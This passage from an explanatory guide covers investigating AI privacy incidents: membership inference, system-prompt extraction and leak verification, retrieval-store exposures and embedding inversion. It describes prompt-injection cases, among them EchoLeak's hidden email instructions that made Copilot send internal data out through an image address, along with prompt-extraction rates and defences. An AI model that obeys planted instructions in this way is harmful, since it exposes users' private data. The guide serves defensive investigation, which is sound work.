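Only five of the 104 positive results are right, or about 5%. A negative result is hardly more informative, because 0.96% of the texts that tested negative (95 of 9,896) are members, compared with 1% before the test.

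How far a positive result can be trusted depends heavily on the evidence the investigator already has. If half of the candidates were in the training data, a positive result from the same test would be right 83% of the time. Membership inference is therefore a poor way to start a case, though it may add something to one that is already strong.

In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) try to limit the share of positive results that are wrong (95% in the table). Their method can be added to existing tests, but they acknowledge that the limit is hard to guarantee, because the tester usually doesn't know how scores are distributed and the scores of different texts can depend on one another.

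### How strong are the best tests?

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA at a scale beyond most investigators' budgets. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each main test. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the test scores a random member higher than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

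Under typical training conditions, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The model with about a billion parameters scored only 0.553. The test was stronger when models trained on the same data more than once. For a 44-million-parameter model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

These models are very small by current standards, so the exact figures won't carry over to larger ones, where detection is probably harder. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from any single text weakens as developers train larger models on more data with fewer repetitions. Some newer methods therefore test for a whole dataset by combining the signals from many texts. That could help a publisher with a million articles, but it wouldn't help someone find out whether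 a model was trained on their phone number.

A membership inference test can perform poorly on average and still identify some people reliably. *TRAP* cites an audit of medical imaging models in which the test barely beat chance overall but identified some patients' membership almost perfectly. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. A low AUC therefore doesn't justify assuring an individual that nobody could tell whether their records were in the training set.

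Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found no correlation between how easily membership inference detected a text and how easily they could extract it from the model. A positive membership test is therefore poor evidence that the model will reproduce the text, which is usually what the person affected wants to know.

### Can anyone measure the false-positive rate afterwards?

The calculation in the table assumed that the investigator knew the false-positive rate, which is the chance that the test would flag a model trained in the same way but without the disputed text. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can measure this rate soundly after the fact for a large commercial model. The investigator would have to repeatedly train models without the disputed text, at enormous expense and without knowing the rest of the training set.

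Testers often check for false positives using text written after the model's training, which the model can't have seen. But newer text also differs in other ways, such as mentioning recent events, so a test may only be detecting the text's age. Some methods that reported an AUC of about 0.8 used this kind of comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues note that current methods often barely beat guessing in a controlled test.

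Another substitute is an unpublished draft of the same text. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with this by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had not been trained on the *Harry Potter* novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data included reviews, news stories and encyclopedia articles about him. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the book.

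Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests also frequently wrongly flag texts or images that merely resemble training data. The retailer's support chats follow a script, so a test might flag an unused chat because it is nearly identical to one the retailer used for training.

The objection doesn't apply to developers who control the whole training process. If the cost were low enough, the retailer could fine-tune several copies of its model with and without a particular chat and measure the false-positive rate directly. Membership inference is therefore most reliable for these developers, but they also need it least, because they have the training files and can search them.

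An outsider can get a sound result by preparing in advance. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a canary at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible strings and planting it in the data before anyone trains on it. Later, the tester ranks all the strings by how probable the suspect model finds them. If the planted string is among the top $k$, the chance that this happened without training on it is at most

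$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

This could help the retailer if somebody stole its support chats from storage and a rival's assistant later seemed to draw on them. Suppose the retailer had generated 1,000 random codes and planted one in the files. If the rival's model ranked that code among the ten most probable, the false-positive rate would be at most 1%. The retailer would need access to the model's token probabilities, which a rival may not offer, and it would have to keep the code out of anything it published. A top-ten ranking would show that the stolen files had reached the rival's training data, but not who had taken them.

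## What does a leaked system prompt expose, and what should be done about it?

The furniture retailer's assistant quoted a refund limit that appears only in its system prompt, so at least part of the prompt has leaked. The retailer needs less outside help with this than with a training-data leak, because it wrote the prompt, keeps the old versions and can read the whole text in a few minutes. How much the leak matters depends on what the prompt contains.

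### What system prompts contain

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides a system prompt's contents into the model's role, the format of its answers, the tools it may use, the reasoning steps it should follow and its safety rules. A prompt that only sets a role may be about 100 tokens long, while some commercial prompts run to 4,000.

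For their study *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and obtained system prompt content from 1,064 of them. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application did its job, but few contained anything more sensitive.

| Contents | Share of leaked prompts | What an outsider gains |
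|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and rules | All | A way to imitate the application, and knowledge of its limits |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | Specific targets for a further attack |
| Text from the application's knowledge base | 4.7% | Private documents |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | Names, phone numbers, home addresses |
| Credentials and private service addresses | 1.6% | Possible access to other systems |
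| The platform's own defence rules | 0.8% | Clues to what the model will refuse |

About 17 applications, or 1.6%, had credentials in their prompts. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained a key for the mapping service Amap. Anyone who read the prompt could have used the key.

Alibaba and Baidu gave a medium severity rating to the leaks that Yang and colleagues reported to them. A single rating makes little sense when one prompt contains a working key and another only sets the model's tone. The 2026 OWASP list uses a wider scale. According to *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security training company SecureFlag, an exposure is informational if the context held no secrets and no security-relevant logic. It is critical if the context held credentials, or if the application relied on secrecy to control access.

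By that scale, leaking the refund limit is a minor loss if the retailer's server refuses larger refunds whatever the model writes. If only the prompt enforces the limit, the retailer has a serious problem that existed before the leak.

### Prompts that developers publish

Some developers have decided that their prompts needn't be secret. xAI published the system prompt of its assistant Grok on GitHub in 2025, and Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Just Ask* to check a text they had extracted from Grok. The prompt includes a commitment to truthfulness and instructions on where to send people who ask about subscriptions, and anyone who extracts it learns only what they could have read on GitHub. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming assistants, are open source, so anyone can recover their prompts from the code.

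Leaking a system prompt that the developer has already published exposes nothing the developer meant to keep secret. But the live prompt may be newer than the published one, and the context may also contain a user's details. An investigator should therefore compare the leaked text with the published version and treat only the differences as exposed.

Developers sometimes distribute a prompt without meaning to. Zheng and colleagues compared the instructions they obtained from Claude Code with text others had recovered from its installation package. If a prompt ships inside a program, every customer has a copy, so finding it online doesn't show that the model disclosed it.

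### Is the leaked text the real prompt?

A model asked for its system prompt may invent plausible instructions. Zheng and colleagues questioned 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave sufficiently similar accounts. All 41 extractions succeeded by this measure, but only 2% of the recovered prompts were verbatim, and 68% contained little beyond a basic identity and generic guidelines. Eleven models named the wrong developer.

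An API request often has no system prompt unless the caller supplies one, so some of these models may have had nothing to reveal and described how they usually behave. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement between attempts, not accuracy. They also checked some extractions against known prompts. Their version of Grok's prompt had an embedding similarity of 0.89 to the published one, where 1 is a perfect match, but the figure for Codex CLI was only 0.67.

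Yang and colleagues asked developers to confirm leaks where possible. Otherwise, they accepted a leak only if at least seven of ten repeats gave consistent content and two reviewers agreed. This is a sensible procedure for outsiders, but a model can also invent a prompt and repeat it consistently.

The retailer has the original, so it can measure the overlap directly. In a study that began in 2023, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used two measures. An exact match required every sentence of the prompt to appear in the attacker's guess. An approximate match required

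$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p, g)|}{|p|} \geq 0.9,$$

where $p$ is the real prompt, $g$ is the guess, and LCS is the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In other words, the guess had to contain at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order.

Such measures can give a high score to text that reverses the original's meaning. Li and colleagues cite an instruction to open a user's calendar, identify meetings and summarise them. A version that told the model to refuse all three tasks scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a faithful paraphrase scored 27. The reversed version keeps about 95% of the original's words in order, so it would also pass the 90% test.

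A better method is for the retailer to list the items in its prompt, such as each rule, amount and tool name, and mark which ones appear correctly in the leaked text. Unusual details, such as a refund limit of 185 dollars or a tool name with a developer's spelling mistake, are the strongest evidence of a leak because they are much harder to guess than "You are a helpful assistant for a furniture shop". The retailer can also send the same request to the model with no system prompt. Anything that also appears in that answer is poor evidence of a leak.

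The details can also date the leak. Suppose version 14 of the prompt, in force from 3 to 28 May, added a rule about garden furniture, and version 15 raised the refund limit from 150 to 185 dollars. A text with the garden rule and the old limit must come from version 14. If somebody posts it in July, the retailer should check for misuse from 3 May onward, because the person may have had it for two months. A missing rule is weaker evidence that the text comes from an earlier version, since the model may have left the rule out.

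When Zhang and colleagues extracted the prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, their text differed from an already public version dated 4 March. It lacked three of that version's sentences and had one extra, and the differences were the same when they extracted it in other languages. They thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. The extracted text also gave the current date as 13 March. Many applications insert details like this into a fixed template, so an investigator should set them aside before comparing versions, but keep them as evidence of when the leak happened.

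### How often do prompts leak?

In their controlled experiments, Zhang and colleagues hid prompts from three collections behind 11 models and sent each up to 105 requests. The share of prompts they recovered approximately ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B, a small research model, to 95% for the largest Llama 2 chat model. For GPT-4, they recovered 86% approximately and 63% exactly. The hidden prompts were mostly short and had no instructions to keep them secret, so this was an easy test by later standards.

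The models have changed since then, but prompts still leak. For *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) placed a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models to protect it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code and succeeded with 296 models, or 82%. Of the other 67, 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17, so they were not all shown to be resistant.

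The random code is much clearer evidence of a leak than ordinary prose would be, because no model could have guessed it. But the result shows only that each of the 296 models leaked one meaningless string at least once. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that the models wouldn't necessarily leak sensitive information consistently. Yang and colleagues' evidence is more useful for a deployer because they tested real applications, finding leak rates between 81% and 93.5% on the six platforms.

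Longer prompts are harder to recover, but length gives only limited protection. Li and colleagues tried an older extraction method on 150 prompts of increasing complexity, and it recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured. It also did worse when the application showed users only a final answer. Their own method did better in these conditions.

Telling the model to keep its instructions secret does little. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on four leading models, such an instruction reduced the average similarity between the extracted and real prompts from 0.719 to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A much longer instruction describing known kinds of attack reduced the average to 0.587. It is hard to judge how much protection that gives without knowing how similar two unrelated assistant prompts would be.

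### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

An outsider can also work out an equivalent prompt without ever seeing the original. Zhao and colleagues count this as prompt theft, and their formal definition is

$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_{P} \{\, \mathrm{sim}(P, P^*) : \mathrm{sim}(M(P,x), M(P^*,x)) > \tau,\ \forall x \in X_{test} \,\}.$$

Here $P^*$ is the hidden prompt and $M(P,x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$ under a candidate prompt $P$. The best candidate is the one closest to the hidden prompt among those whose answers have a similarity above the threshold $\tau$ on every test input.

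The attacker can check the reconstruction's answers but can't calculate its similarity to the hidden prompt, $P^*$. Only someone who has $P^*$, such as the retailer, can do that. Many different prompts can produce similar answers (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026, *PTP*), so a reconstruction that behaves correctly may still be worded quite differently.

In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested earlier prompt-recovery methods on 500 synthetic system prompts. The best method, which infers a prompt from a set of ordinary answers, scored 91 out of 100 for similarity of meaning but never recovered a prompt exactly.

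Someone who reconstructs a system prompt from the model's answers can recover only what affects those answers. An outsider can find the retailer's refund limit by asking for refunds of different sizes, and OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* makes the same point about guardrails in general. But a random database password doesn't affect ordinary answers, so if the posted text contains the real password, somebody obtained it verbatim, from the model or from somewhere else. If the text contains only a good paraphrase of the rules, it is not evidence that the password leaked, though the retailer should still replace any password it finds in the prompt.

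### What to repair

The retailer should first revoke every credential in the prompt, without waiting to confirm the leak. Deleting a key from the prompt doesn't stop it from working, so the retailer must revoke it with the service that issued it. It should also check older versions of the prompt for keys that a developer may have removed without revoking. The service's logs can show whether anyone else has used a key, and the retailer should check them back to the day the key was added to the prompt.

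The next repair is to move access rules into code. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt contains a daily transaction limit of 5,000 dollars. If a customer persuades the model to ignore the limit, the bank's server should still refuse the transaction. SecureFlag describes a support assistant that gives customers better service according to a membership code in the prompt. Someone who learns the code could pretend to be a premium customer. The application should look up membership from the customer's login instead of relying on what they type.

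The retailer can test whether this repair has worked. Li and colleagues measure the "adversarial utility" of an extracted prompt as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\theta'} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{w/o}},$$

the success rate of a further attack with the extracted prompt minus the rate without it. Suppose testers working on a copy of the assistant obtain an oversized refund in 5% of attempts without the prompt and 20% with it. The leak has added 15 percentage points. Once the server enforces the limit, both rates should fall to zero, and knowledge of the prompt no longer helps with that attack.

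If the prompt named tools or service addresses, the retailer has to find out whether anyone used them. Signs include requests that reached a tool from outside the retailer's own servers, calls with parameters the assistant doesn't normally use, and visitors who typed an internal tool name into the chat. The retailer should also record attempts that the server refused, since they suggest somebody read the prompt and acted on it. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in the programming assistant Windsurf that let attackers use leaked prompt logic to misuse a poorly protected tool and take configuration files.

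Rewriting a leaked system prompt has limited value because it can't withdraw copies already posted, and the new version is likely to be about as easy to extract. Rewriting makes sense when the prompt contains something that should never have been there, such as an employee's phone number. It can also help when a rule stops working once people know it. For example, if the prompt tells the model to send any claim that mentions a wedding gift to a human reviewer, a fraudster can avoid review by not mentioning the gift. It is better, though, to run that check in the application, where the model never sees it. Rewording the rest of the prompt risks breaking an assistant that works, and the retailer would have to test it again.

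### Should a system prompt be secret?

OWASP says a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. In its view, the main risk comes from storing credentials in the prompt or letting the model decide who may do what, rather than from the disclosure itself. The 2026 edition extends this position to all hidden context, which it says developers should assume "is discoverable" (quoted by Invicti).

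Li and colleagues call system prompts key intellectual property and argue that extraction lets a rival copy a sophisticated service at almost no cost. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues similarly observed that many products rely on a rented model and that the prompt is their most significant component. Given six candidate models and a close guess at the prompt, they also identified the right model for 72% of 60 test services. A rival who identified the model this way could rent it and paste in the prompt.

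Reusing a leaked system prompt would copy the application's behaviour without training anything, so it isn't function extraction. The incident record should list the system prompt as exposed and leave the entry for model function unchanged.

The two positions are largely compatible, because OWASP is concerned with security and the other side mainly with commercial value, and a commercially valuable prompt can still be a bad place to store a password. They disagree about how much effort to spend on keeping the prompt secret, which depends on the product. The furniture retailer's prompt is of little use to anyone without its stock, order records and delivery vans, but a small company that sells a writing assistant may have little to protect besides its prompt. Published research doesn't settle how much such companies lose from a leak, since it mostly measures how much of a prompt attackers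 recover, not how many customers leave.

Strong defences can also make ordinary answers worse. Yang and colleagues tested seven defences on small open models, scoring both leakage and the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. With Llama 3.1 8B, defences that only added text to the prompt kept quality above 7 but had leakage scores between 5.6 and 7.1. The two that replaced the readable prompt with learned numerical vectors cut leakage to 1.1, but quality fell to 5.3 and 4.4. Yang and colleagues' own defence, which adds such vectors after the written instructions, matched the best of these on leakage with over 33% better usability on average. It requires access to the model's internals, which a retailer renting a model through an ordinary API doesn't have.

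An output filter is easier to add. Zhang and colleagues tried one that blocked any answer that shared five consecutive words with the prompt. It stopped all the simple attacks on three models, but attackers who asked for the text in an altered form still recovered about 72% of prompts from the largest Llama 2 model. A filter that strict would also block legitimate answers if the retailer's prompt quoted its public returns policy. OWASP still recommends an independent check on outputs, and a more tolerant filter seems worthwhile if it is cheap and nothing important depends on it. It would stop casual copying and leave a record of attempts. A company that wants to claim its prompt as a trade secret may also have a legal reason to restrict access.

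### Memory, tool results and personal data

The rest of the hidden context may include personal data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) distinguishes extracting system instructions from broader privacy leakage, and notes that success at one doesn't establish success at the other. If an attacker obtains the retailer's refund rules, the retailer still has to check whether any customer's details were also exposed.

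The same text can be harmless in one conversation and a serious leak in another. Suppose a tool looks up an order and returns the customer's full record, including her address, when the assistant needs only the delivery date. Printing the address to that customer reveals hidden context but tells her nothing new, while printing it to a stranger exposes personal data. An investigator needs to know whose data the tool returned and who received the answer.

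Data can leak to someone else even when only the intended user sees the answer. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2024 incident in which a message planted in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI assistant leak data from a victim's private channels through a malicious link. In another, from 2025, a planted report on GitHub led a developer's assistant to publish data from private code repositories. The investigator therefore has to check both the tool calls and any links in the answer.

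Personal data also need a different response from credentials, because a retailer can't cancel a customer's address and issue a new one. The retailer should limit the tool so that each request returns only the necessary fields for the logged-in customer. Then it should search the logs for every other conversation in which the tool returned the wrong record.

When long-term memory leaks, the application probably saved a note under the wrong account or fetched it for the wrong user. The investigator should compare the account identifier on the note with the one on the session, and preserve a copy before deleting anything. If the assistant has already repeated the note in a conversation, removing it from one account isn't enough, because the application may have saved that conversation as a new memory. The investigator should also check hidden reasoning, such as the text taken from OpenAI's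 models in July 2026, for other people's details that the model may have repeated.

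## How is an exposure of the retrieval store confirmed and contained?

The furniture retailer can read its whole system prompt in a few minutes, but its retrieval store holds thousands of documents. Two of them, the memo about weak seams and a customer's delivery note, have appeared in answers to people who had no right to see them. The retailer has to find the fault that exposed them, work out which other documents it may have exposed, and identify the people whose details appear in all these documents.

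### How a document reaches the context

The application splits each document added to the store into passages called chunks. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested a common arrangement in which chunks have a fixed length and overlap by 20%. The overlap helps keep sentences near a boundary intact, but a phone number can then appear in two chunks, so deleting one chunk may not remove the number from the store.

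An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces 1,536 numbers whether the passage is a line or a page long. The store usually keeps the embedding with the passage's text, the source document's name and a copy of the document's access rights.

When a customer asks a question, the same embedding model converts the question, and the application looks for the passages closest to it. Most systems measure closeness by cosine similarity,

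$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|},$$

where $q$ is the question's embedding and $d$ is the passage's. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The application takes the passages with the highest scores, five in the retailer's case. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, describe a common refinement: the system fetches a larger batch, such as 50 passages, and a second model called a reranker reads each one alongside the question and keeps the best few.

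Similarity search ranks passages without considering who is asking. A stranger's delivery note may well be the best match for a question about deliveries, so the application also needs a permission filter. The filter either limits the search to passages the user may read or discards the forbidden ones afterwards. The remaining passages go into the context with the system prompt and the question. An instruction in the system prompt to keep staff documents private can't replace the filter, because the model would still receive the text.

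| Failure | Where it occurs | Evidence that confirms it | What sets the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application serves a passage to a user without rights to it | At the permission filter | A retrieval record that pairs the user with a document outside that user's rights | The passages retrieved in the unauthorised sessions |
| Hidden instructions in a document make the system send data out | After the passage enters the context | A retrieved passage with instructions in it, and a tool call or link to an outside address | Everything in the affected contexts, and whatever the model then fetched |
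| An intruder reads the database directly | In the store itself, outside the retrieval process | Logins, queries or downloads that didn't come from the application | Whatever the intruder read or, without logs, whatever the intruder could have read |

### A filter that fails

The retailer's log shows that a delivery note only staff should be able to open was retrieved for an anonymous visitor. That confirms the first failure in the table, but the retailer still has to find its cause. The filter may never have run, or it may have run correctly on a wrong label because an employee had saved the note in a public folder. To find out, the retailer can repeat the request on a copy of the system without logging in and check the filter's decision. If a programming error let the note through, every restricted document may be at risk, whereas a wrong label puts at risk only the documents that share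 it.

Microsoft had a different kind of filter failure in early 2026. Companies can set rules that stop its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, from processing messages labelled confidential. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was processing such messages despite a rule against it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a 3 February advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Items in other folders don't appear to have been affected.

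The reported facts don't show that the Copilot bug led to privacy breaches, although OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, says it did. Those two folders normally hold a user's own messages, and nothing in the advisory's account establishes that Copilot gave one person's mail to another. A company investigating its own case should record a failed control and mark the retrieval store as not yet determined until it has checked who received what, starting with shared mailboxes.

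Filters can also cover less than their owners assume. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), a notice first published on 19 February, announced that label-based rules would apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stored them. An update on 6 April scheduled the change to start in mid-April. Until then, the same label could protect a file in one location but not in another.

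### A document with hidden instructions

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a weakness in Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the reply then included an image address containing internal data. The employee's software automatically contacted that address to load the image, which sent the data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

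Microsoft fixed the Copilot weakness and reported no known use of it against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores rate how dangerous the weakness was, not what was lost, so a company that used Copilot at the time would need evidence from its own records before listing any document as exposed.

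An investigator who checks only permissions could miss this kind of incident. The employee may have been allowed to read the internal material, in which case the filter worked and the retrieval log contains no violation. The useful evidence is an email from a stranger among the retrieved passages, followed by a request to an unfamiliar address.

Even that request may not appear in the company's own records. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so it could be missing from both the user's browser and the deploying company's monitoring. A deployer in that position has to ask the provider for the record of web requests.

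### Direct access to the database

On 28 February 2026, an AI agent belonging to the security company CodeWall gained access to the production database of Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent had no credentials and needed two hours to get full read and write access. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the agent could reach 3.68 million passages from the retrieval store, 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 95 system prompts. CodeWall notified McKinsey on 1 March, and the firm shut the exposed access points the next day, according to ig.technology.

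CodeWall and McKinsey describe the loss differently. The Stack quotes CodeWall's claim to have exposed "the entire knowledge base feeding the AI". CyberMaterial reports McKinsey's position that the sensitive files stayed secure, although their names were visible. Both accounts could be accurate, because a retrieval store normally holds a second copy of each document's text, divided into passages. If Lilli's passages contained readable text, the agent could have read the documents' contents without opening the original files.

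All these figures count what the agent could have read, which may be far more than it did read. McKinsey would need the database's own logs to find out what the agent read and whether anybody else had used the same opening earlier. The retrieval log would not show this, because an intruder who queries the database directly bypasses the assistant. Write access would also let an intruder alter passages or system prompts, so McKinsey would need to check those for changes.

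### Counting the passages that may have leaked

If the documents left through the assistant, the log of retrieved passages sets the scope. Suppose the retailer finds three unauthorised sessions. Each made 40 queries, and the application put five passages into the context each time. The most that could have entered the context is

$$3 \times 40 \times 5 = 600 \text{ passages}.$$

The queries will have returned some passages more than once. If the log contains passage identifiers, the retailer can remove the repeats, and might be left with 240 different passages from 90 documents. If the log recorded only the number of passages, the retailer knows that no more than 600 left the store but not which ones, so anyone named in any document could be affected. It can try to recover the list by rerunning the 120 queries on a preserved copy of the index, if nobody has changed the index since.

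The visible answers give the lower bound. Suppose they contain recognisable text from 70 of the 240 passages, and those 70 came from 38 documents. The three sessions then exposed between 70 and 240 passages, and between 38 and 90 documents.

The upper bound may be too low if the retailer has missed a session, or if the assistant searches several times for one question, as many newer assistants do. Counting searches is safer than counting customer messages. The lower bound is too low if the retailer looks only for identical wording, because an answer that "cushions from that batch tend to split" reveals the point of the memo without quoting it. Qi and colleagues therefore measured overlap in wording and similarity in meaning separately. Similarity in meaning can overcount, since the model may have found the same fact in a public document.

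For urgent protective steps, the retailer should use the upper bound. If one of the 240 passages contains a warehouse door code, changing the code takes little effort, even if the assistant never printed it. The retailer should use the lower bound for any claim about what somebody saw, including an accusation that a visitor took documents. It can tell the customers in the 70 passages that a stranger received their details, but can tell the rest only that this may have happened. In a report to management or a regulator, it makes sense to give both numbers and explain how the retailer arrived at them.

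With hidden instructions, data can leave without appearing in an answer, so the retailer would also have to count text in outgoing emails, links and tool calls towards the lower bound.

### How much can an outsider extract?

Qi and colleagues compared six methods of extracting documents through an assistant, using stores built from medical questions, company emails, *Harry Potter* text and Pokémon articles. They kept retrieval and reproduction apart, much as the two bounds do. For retrieval, they divided the number of different target passages retrieved by the total number of passages returned:

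$$EE^R = \frac{\left| \left( \bigcup_t R^t \right) \cap D^* \right|}{\sum_t |R^t|}.$$

Here $R^t$ is the set of passages returned for query $t$, and $D^*$ is the set of passages the attacker wants. If the attacker wants anything in the store, the retailer's three sessions score 240 out of 600, or 40%.

Without defences, the average score ranged from 11.7% for queries made of random text to 60.9% for a method that chose each query to reach parts of the store it had not yet covered. At those rates, 600 returned passages would include about 70 and 365 different passages, respectively. The rate depends on the size of the store and the number of queries, so the retailer can't use these figures in place of its own log, but they illustrate how much a count of 600 could overstate the loss.

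Methods that openly told the model to repeat its context also got much more verbatim text than one that asked ordinary-looking questions, which mostly received paraphrases. A filter that rejected suspicious requests blocked most of the open demands but missed the ordinary-looking questions. The retailer's list of blocked requests therefore doesn't include every attempt, so the retailer should also examine sessions that retrieved an unusual number of documents.

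Another defence discards any passage whose similarity to the question falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 or more, almost nothing leaked by any method, but the system also missed many passages that honest users needed. None of the defences in the benchmark checks whether the user is allowed to read the document. They can limit the damage from a broken permission filter, but the retailer still has to repair the filter.

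### When a document's presence is the secret

An outsider's confirming that a document is in the store may be a breach, even if the outsider obtains none of the store's text. For example, an outsider could learn that a clinic has a file on a particular patient, or that the retailer has drafted a settlement with a particular supplier.

In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well someone who already has a document can tell whether it is in the store. They asked the assistant five questions about the document and checked whether the document supported the statements in the answers. This method reached an AUC of up to 0.991 on three collections of scientific and medical texts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one of the models they tested, the AUC stayed around 0.90 when they added common defences.

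Membership inference on training data did much worse, with an AUC of 0.553 for the billion-parameter model that Hayes and colleagues trained. The difference isn't surprising, because a model may have absorbed almost nothing from one training document among millions, whereas a retrieval system is built to find the relevant document and answer from it. But the high retrieval score depends on what else the store contains. If two documents make the same points, an answer drawn from one will seem to confirm that the other is in the store.

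Such questions are also hard to spot. GPT-4, used as a detector, caught about 6% of them, and a similarity-based detector wrongly flagged up to 88% of harmless queries. The retailer doesn't need the outsider's test, since it can check its own retrieval store. But when it counts leaked passages, it should also note any document whose existence is sensitive, even if no answer quoted it.

### Why leaked embeddings count as leaked text

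Suppose an intruder copies only the embeddings. A list of 1,536 numbers means nothing to a human reader, and companies have sometimes treated embeddings as safe to share for that reason. Embedding inversion recovers the text from them. If $e$ is the stolen embedding and $\phi$ is the embedding model, the attacker looks for the text whose own embedding is closest to the stolen one:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos(\phi(x), e).$$

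Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered text from embeddings without trying every possible text, which would be infeasible. They trained one model to guess the text and another to revise the guess by comparing its embedding with the stolen one. With up to 50 rounds of revision and a search over several candidates in each round, the method exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages embedded with one open model. For an OpenAI model of the time, the rate was 61% at 32 tokens and 8% at about 81. The method also recovered 89% of the full names in short extracts from clinical notes, into which other researchers had inserted invented names.

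In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiment and got 94%. They confirmed that the method is sensitive to text length and does worse on texts unlike those it was trained on. They also tried passwords, which have no meaning for an embedding to capture, and recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones from an OpenAI model's embeddings. Each password was embedded alone, so the rates could be very different for a password inside a long document.

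Newer commercial embeddings are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the 2023 method to texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. Ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, they recovered exact matches for 47.4% of health questions from text-embedding-3-small, but only 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. The health questions often followed set patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how many names or numbers they recovered.

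A retailer's passages are usually longer than any of these texts, so an attacker would probably recover few of them word for word. That gives limited protection when the sensitive part is a name and a complaint. Morris and colleagues recovered only 26% of complete notes exactly, but they recovered names far more often.

Attackers also need less preparation than they did in 2023. The correction model in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) works on embedding models that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Raelijohn and colleagues describe a 2026 method, Zero2Text, that needs no training or leaked examples, only the ability to send texts to the same embedding model. Keeping the model's name secret is weak protection, because in their experiments they identified it from the documents a system returned. Inversion has also spread beyond plain text. *Inverting Multi-Vector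 Visual Document Indices* (2026) applies it to stored indexes of page images.

Altering the embeddings can make the original text harder to recover. Seputis and colleagues rounded them to 8-bit values, and on one collection the overlap between recovered and original wording fell from 63 to 21 out of 100, while search quality barely changed. But they used inversion models trained on unaltered embeddings, and an attacker who trained on rounded ones might do better. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number does not help, because an attacker can undo it by scaling each embedding back to a standard length, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out.

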